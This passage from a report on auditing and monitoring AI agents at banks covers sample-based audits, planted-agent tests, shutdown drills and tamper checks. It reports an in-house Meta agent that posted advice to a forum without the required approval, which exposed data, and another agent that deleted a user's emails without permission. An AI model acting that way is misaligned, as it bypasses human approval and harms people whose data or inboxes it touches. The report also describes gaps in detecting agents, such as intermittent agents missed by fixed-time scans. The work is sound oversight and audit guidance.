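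None of these statements proves that anyone chose the figure to please senior managers. The union accuses the bank of presenting job cuts as innovation, while the bank admits only that its assessment was incomplete. A central risk function doesn't have to determine the motive, because the same check would catch a flattering measure whether the manager who chose it believed in the new tool or needed an excuse for cuts.

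That check is a weekly report on all incoming calls, calls answered by staff, repeat calls, waiting times and overtime. It should start several months before the launch and include the same weeks of the previous year, since calls to a bank vary with the season. Overtime would have been particularly useful because it comes from payroll, which the bot's owner presumably doesn't control. If overtime rises while calls are supposedly falling, somebody should find out why before the bank cuts any jobs.

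The bank apologised to the 45 employees, who could keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment. One of them told shareholders that some of the jobs offered back differed from those the bank had cut. Such cuts also affect supervision, because contact-centre staff hear about a bot's mistakes from customers and take over its work when the bank suspends it. If Aldermere cut those jobs because of a misleading figure, it would receive fewer error reports and find it harder to stop the agent.

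### Meta: advice that nobody approved

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent was supposed to show its answer only to the engineer, but it also posted the answer on the forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, Meta staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to see.

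The Information broke the story after seeing an internal incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) gives the fullest account of Meta's response. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

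Meta's spokesperson said that the agent only posted an answer and that the employee knew it came from a bot. The spokesperson added that the engineer who acted on the advice could have avoided the incident by making other checks. That criticism of the engineer is fair, but the agent had already bypassed an approval before the engineer acted. Readers of a company forum might also assume that a colleague has checked the advice posted there.

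The published accounts don't identify an owner for the agent. It may have had one, so "no owner" is an inference from how responsibility was spread. One employee asked the question, an engineer ran the agent, and somebody acted on an answer that the engineer had not approved. Nobody seems to have been responsible for checking the advice before it affected access to data.

A central team at a bank would find such an incident hard to spot in its logs. It might see a harmless-looking forum post by an agent and a change to access settings by an authorized employee. Software that looks for dangerous actions by agents would ignore the change because a person made it. The case also supports the tiering grid's medium rating for agents that only advise people but could contribute to severe harm.

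An immediate alert for any post that skips a required approval would help. With one, somebody at Meta could perhaps have removed the answer before anyone used it, although the accounts don't give the time available. It would also help to add a field to the record of each change to a sensitive system, where the employee enters whether an agent suggested the change and who checked it. Without that field, the bank would count the incident as a human error and record nothing against the agent.

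Such errors also need a common code. The Verge reports that a month earlier an agent from OpenClaw, an open-source platform, had deleted emails from a Meta employee's inbox without permission. If staff file incidents by product, the deleted emails and the forum post would seem unrelated, whereas a code such as "acted without approval" would group them as two incidents in two months.

### How each failure looks from the centre

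| Failure | Clearest example | What the centre is likely to see | Figure that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the list or the data | JPMorgan | Few alerts, as if the activity were clean | Records received, compared with an independent count |
| Signal sent to nobody | Knight Capital | No open alerts | Warnings that no named person has acknowledged |
| Measure chosen to please | Commonwealth Bank, if the union is right | Steady improvement | The result the tool was meant to change, from a source its owner doesn't control |
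| No owner | Meta, by inference | Ordinary actions by several people | Actions that nobody was responsible for checking |

The first two rows rest on regulators' findings and are much better supported than the other two. The categories overlap, since Knight had both an incomplete list and unread emails, but they are worth separating because they need different fixes. Aldermere could register every agent and still send its warnings to a mailbox nobody reads, and a new alert system would not stop a business line from picking flattering figures.

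All four failures can produce a report with no red entries. The centre can't tell from the number of incidents alone whether a business line has reliable agents, a broken feed or staff who don't report errors.

The longer an agent goes without reporting an error, the more likely it is that its feed is broken. Suppose each of Aldermere's 60 high-tier agents has about a one-in-five chance each month of making an error that its monitoring should report, and six of the 60 feeds are broken and report nothing. After one month, about 49 agents have reported no errors, including the six with broken feeds. After a year, only about ten have reported none, including the same six. This assumes that all the agents are equally prone to error and that each month is independent of the last. In practice, a few agents may be reliable enough to go a year without an error, but the central team should check that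 their feeds work.

Aldermere should reserve some of its reviewers' time for the agents that have gone longest without reporting, starting with those that can move money. Many teams would instead send their reviewers to the agents with the most error reports, which do need attention but at least have working reporting.

The bank can also have every feed send a daily count of runs and errors, even when there are no errors. The central report could then distinguish "no errors in 1,400 runs" from "no data since 3 November". Missing data should have an owner and a deadline, just like a reported error.

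## Testing whether the reporting works

Aldermere's central team can check its own feeds every day, but internal auditors and bank examiners also have to judge the team itself. Auditors and examiners should therefore start from facts the team doesn't control, such as payments that left the bank, and check whether the team's dashboards and reports account for them.

The auditor should write down what counts as a pass before looking at any results. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an auditor can properly audit a claim about an agent only after settling the policy, scope, records and decision rule. Otherwise, an auditor who finds 57 good records out of 60 may then choose 95% as the target. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for its examiners, similarly forbids them to change the tolerated failure rate after selecting a sample.

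### From a payment back to the records

The most useful test starts with things agents did and works backwards:

1. List last month's payments, letters and account changes by agents, using the business systems that carried them out and not the agents' traces.
2. Pick 60 at random.
3. Give the records to a reviewer from outside the business line, who may not ask the team for help.
4. For each action, have the reviewer identify the agent, its model and instructions, the data it used, and the limit or approval that allowed the action.
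5. Compare the result with the business system.

The pass mark is 60 out of 60. Public auditors use similar standards. An audit guide from the US housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG, 2011) sets confidence at 90% to 99% and the tolerable failure rate at 5% to 10%, and allows no failures in the sample.

If the reviewer could not reconstruct 5% of all the actions, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). A sample of 60 with no failures therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. For any sample without failures, the "rule of three" gives this limit as three divided by the number of items checked. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of items checked. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so p is about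 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that there is no risk.

The OCC gives the number of items that must all pass:

| Failure rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
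| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

A 5% limit is generous for agents that move money. Aldermere's registered high-tier agents took 63,000 actions in November, so a 5% failure rate would leave 3,150 that nobody could reconstruct. The bank itself reported gaps in 2.0% of the 63,000 actions, four times its limit of 0.5%. A bank with that many gaps would still pass the 60-action test about 30% of the time. To show that it meets the 0.5% limit, Aldermere would need a sample of 598 actions with no gaps.

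One failure in a sample of 60 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 7.7%, so the bank has not shown that the rate is below 5%, although it may be. The auditor should find the cause of the failure rather than just draw another 60. If a second sample were allowed, a bank with 2% gaps would pass about half the time.

Banks often fail this test because the team has been filling gaps in the records from memory, and a reviewer has only the records. Reviewers can fill gaps too, by assuming that somebody must have approved a payment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes a check for this, though nobody ran it for the paper. The tester plants known violations, deletes some of the records and sees whether the reviewer correctly answers "undecidable". Aldermere's auditor could add five such cases to the 60 and score them separately.

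The list in step 1 leaves out payments an agent made under an employee's login. The auditor can look for these in accounts with activity implausibly fast for a person, but the OCC warns that a sample chosen by judgement can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

Where several agents work in sequence, the auditor should sample whole cases. Suppose each of the three agents on a card dispute passes its own test of 60 cases. Adding their 5% upper limits gives 15% for the whole dispute, which is too pessimistic because all three agents are unlikely to be at their limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this compounding. Tracing 60 complete disputes tests the whole process directly, with a third of the combined sample used in the separate tests.

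### From the inventory to the live agent

The forward test starts with inventory entries and checks them against the running systems. Aldermere has only 60 registered high-tier agents, so the auditor should check all of them, plus a random sample of 59 from the other 340. The auditor should copy the inventory before announcing the test, or owners may correct their entries first.

| What to check | How | Pass mark | Typical way of failing |
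|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Phone without warning and ask what the agent must not do | At least 95% accept the job and can answer | The named owner changed jobs in spring |
| Permissions | Try a $201 refund from a dummy account with the agent's credential | Every action over the limit refused | The limit exists in the agent's instructions but not in the payment system |
| Version | Compare the entry with the agent's latest model call | At least 95% match | The bank approved version 14, but version 16 is running |
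| Retirement | Try the credentials of agents listed as retired | All refused | Someone changed the status but left the credential active |

The auditor can catch some problems before an agent goes live. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes scanning an agent's code and settings for actions that leave no log, data queries with no approval step, and add-ons not locked to a specific version. A clean scan can't guarantee that logging will work once the agent is running, so it doesn't replace the other tests.

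### Planting agents and wrong answers

To test the search for unregistered agents, the auditor can build 20 harmless ones and see how many the central team finds. The test agents should resemble those that staff build. Some could run on the low-code platform and others on developers' laptops, and a few could work under an employee's login or run only once a week.

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that lets agents register and find one another, recommends running its registration tests with an isolated identity and a controlled resource, then cleaning up and keeping the evidence. At Aldermere, each planted agent should have access only to dummy accounts. One senior person outside the central team should hold the list of planted agents, so that they can call off any emergency response the test triggers.

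Aldermere could require the team to find every planted agent that appears able to move money within one working day, and at least 16 of the 20 within 30 days. Agents that run briefly are the most likely to be missed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, planted 12 artificial agents on a Windows computer, along with nine ordinary programs, and ran their own detector five times. It found every agent in most runs, but in a separate experiment only about one scan in three caught an agent that worked intermittently. The detector also missed very short-lived agents and those inside a Linux environment on the same machine.

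If scans run hourly and each has an independent one-in-three chance of catching an agent, the chance of detecting it within eight hours is 96%. But a scan that always runs on the hour may never catch an agent that always runs at five past. Scanning at random times would help, and each scan took only about 0.15 seconds.

The auditor should also plant decoys, because a team that reports every busy script as an agent will find all 20 planted agents but waste a lot of time. Canale and Soulis built "behavioural twins", which run the same programs as the agents but connect to a service without AI. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin, while the researchers' own detector flagged none.

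The result also helps check the earlier estimate of 500 running agents, which assumed that the scan finds unregistered agents as easily as registered ones. The scan found half of the registered agents and 50 unregistered ones. If it finds only six of the 20 planted agents, or 30%, the estimate would rise to about 167 unregistered agents and 567 agents overall. With so few planted agents, the number of unregistered agents could be anywhere from roughly 100 to 340, but the auditor would have good reason to doubt the 80% coverage figure.

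The auditor can test the expert reviewers with planted errors. The auditor takes 50 answers that earlier reviews confirmed were wrong, updates the dates and mixes them into the experts' usual sample, without sending any to customers. A reasonable pass mark is 45. If the experts catch only 40, they probably miss about a fifth of real errors too, and the reported error rate of 2.1% should be nearer 2.6%. This test often fails to measure anything because the experts notice that the planted answers look different from the rest.

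A harder test is whether the bank can find every decision a fault affected. Ren and colleagues suggest injecting a known fault, then counting how many affected decisions a review finds and how many unaffected ones it flags. Aldermere could put an outdated fee document into an isolated copy of its retail agent and ask 500 questions, 40 of which the agent answers using that document. If the team returns 44 answers and 36 are right, it has missed four customers and would have contacted eight unnecessarily. Financial losses are an unreliable guide to which cases were affected. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, the median loss from a successful attack on trading agents was zero.

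### A drill with a clock

At 6 p.m. on a Thursday, the auditor tells the central team to assume that a model a supplier released on 3 August misreads decimal points. The auditor has already worked out the answers from other sources.

| Question | Auditor's source | Pass mark | Typical way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents use this release? | Supplier's bill, gateway log and vendors' replies | Complete list within an hour | The inventory gives the supplier but not the release |
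| Who can stop them? | A call to each shutdown contact | Contacts for payment agents answer within 15 minutes and have the access they need | The contact can see the agent but not stop it |
| Which customers did they affect? | Payment, letter and account systems | Complete list by the end of the next working day | Traces have no customer reference |

The team has to be right as well as fast. Suppose 31 agents use the release and the team names 29 in twenty minutes, but two of those don't use it. The team has missed four agents, and any of them could still be sending payments.

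The auditor should also have one live agent stopped, at a quiet time and with the business line's agreement, and then check the payment system for any payments sent afterwards. If the credit card refund agent is stopped, employees have to take over about 31 disputes an hour. Morrison Foerster notes that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may test suspension, recovery and its fallback processes for more consequential agents.

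### Who can change the records, and who checks them

To test whether the records are protected, the auditor can ask someone on the payments team to tamper with test records using their normal access. That person tries to delete one trace, change $340 to $240 in another, and switch off logging for a test agent. The system passes if it blocks each attempt or alerts internal audit within an hour. Banks tend to fail this test because the platform's administrators, who work for the business line, are exempt from the controls.

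A record that nobody has altered can still mislead if it is incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a survey of 3,413 web addresses that had to exclude 82 because the software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped exactly at its size limit. A fingerprint of such a record would be correct only for the part the software read. The auditor should therefore check whether each important record is complete, which population it came from and what it leaves out.

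An AI tool that helps with the audit may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if both use the same model. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how much extra checkers add when their errors are correlated:

effective number of checkers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

When the correlation between checkers is 0.5, ten of them are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. In the paper's model, an internal audit team that relies on a second agent from the same model family and on the provider's logs uncovers only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. That figure depends heavily on assumed values, so it is not an estimate for any real bank, but the resulting advice takes little effort to apply. Ren and colleagues recommend giving an AI auditor read-only access, using a different model family for it, and having a person check the records it cites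 before signing.

### Whether a report ever changed a decision

The auditor should check what happened after each of the last ten breaches of a limit. Each breach should have led to a dated decision by someone with the authority to make it. If the decision was to cut an agent's permissions, the access-management system should show the cut. A decision to do nothing is acceptable when it comes with a reason, but ten in a row suggest that the limits are wrong or that the committee has no real power.

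When banks fail this test, their minutes usually say the committee "noted" the breach. *Agent Risk Management*, a practitioner's essay, calls monitoring "theatre" if a breached threshold doesn't lead anyone to pause, review or roll back something. An opinion piece in American Banker similarly argues that Enron's risk committee and WorldCom's internal audit were not designed to challenge what managers wanted to believe.

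### Smaller firms and firms that depend on vendors

Suppose a community bank has 12 agents, all inside bought software, and none can move money. It needs a list of the agents and their owners, a way to switch each agent off, a link to complaints and a short drill once a year. One person can check all 12 entries in a morning. The bank doesn't need capture-recapture, planted agents or its own error checker. Newsroom America reports that OCC examiners should tailor their work to a community bank's size, complexity and risk, so a small bank has some support for doing less.

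The backward test doesn't take much less time at a small bank, because the sample size in the OCC's method doesn't depend on the size of the population. The bank can save time only by accepting a weaker conclusion. At half an hour per action, checking 22 actions takes 11 hours. If the bank finds no failures, it can rule out a failure rate above 10% with 90% confidence. That seems adequate for agents that draft letters for employees to check.

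A firm that depends on vendors can't run several of these tests without their help. For agents that affect customers, its contracts should give it:

- records of each run, or access to them within a fixed number of days
- the model and version in use, with notice before either changes
- a retention period at least as long as customers usually take to complain
- a switch that the firm controls, and prompt notice of faults
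- permission to run test cases, and the vendor's participation in drills

If the vendor refuses, even a small firm can still restrict the agent to drafts or buy something else.

The cost of testing should be proportionate to the possible harm. If Aldermere's tests take 200 hours a year at $100 an hour, they cost $20,000. A fault in the fee refund agent could lose $200,000 in a day, so the tests would pay for themselves by preventing one such day every ten years, even without counting harm to customers. For a firm whose worst plausible fault costs $2,000, the same programme would have to prevent ten such faults a year to break even.

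### When passing becomes the goal

A bank can get better at passing these tests without getting better at supervision. Teams may learn which actions auditors tend to sample, or recognise planted agents by their dummy accounts. They may also spend time polishing records instead of fixing the agents. The auditor can partly address these problems by varying the timing, the scenario and the kinds of agent planted, and by keeping the details from the people being tested.

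The larger problem is that even an honest pass is little evidence that the agents work well. Aldermere could reconstruct all 60 actions and find that the agent charged the wrong fee in 20. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a highly independent but badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance". The auditor should record any error in each sampled action as well as whether the records were complete, and report the customers affected next to the pass rate.

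*Agent Risk Management* argues that firms should focus less on certifying an agent as safe and more on whether they can keep bringing it back within acceptable limits as it changes. By that standard, a failed drill that leads a bank to fix its shutdown contacts is more useful than a pass that changes nothing. If a test has produced no failures in three years, the auditor should make it harder, and drop it if the harder version produces none either.
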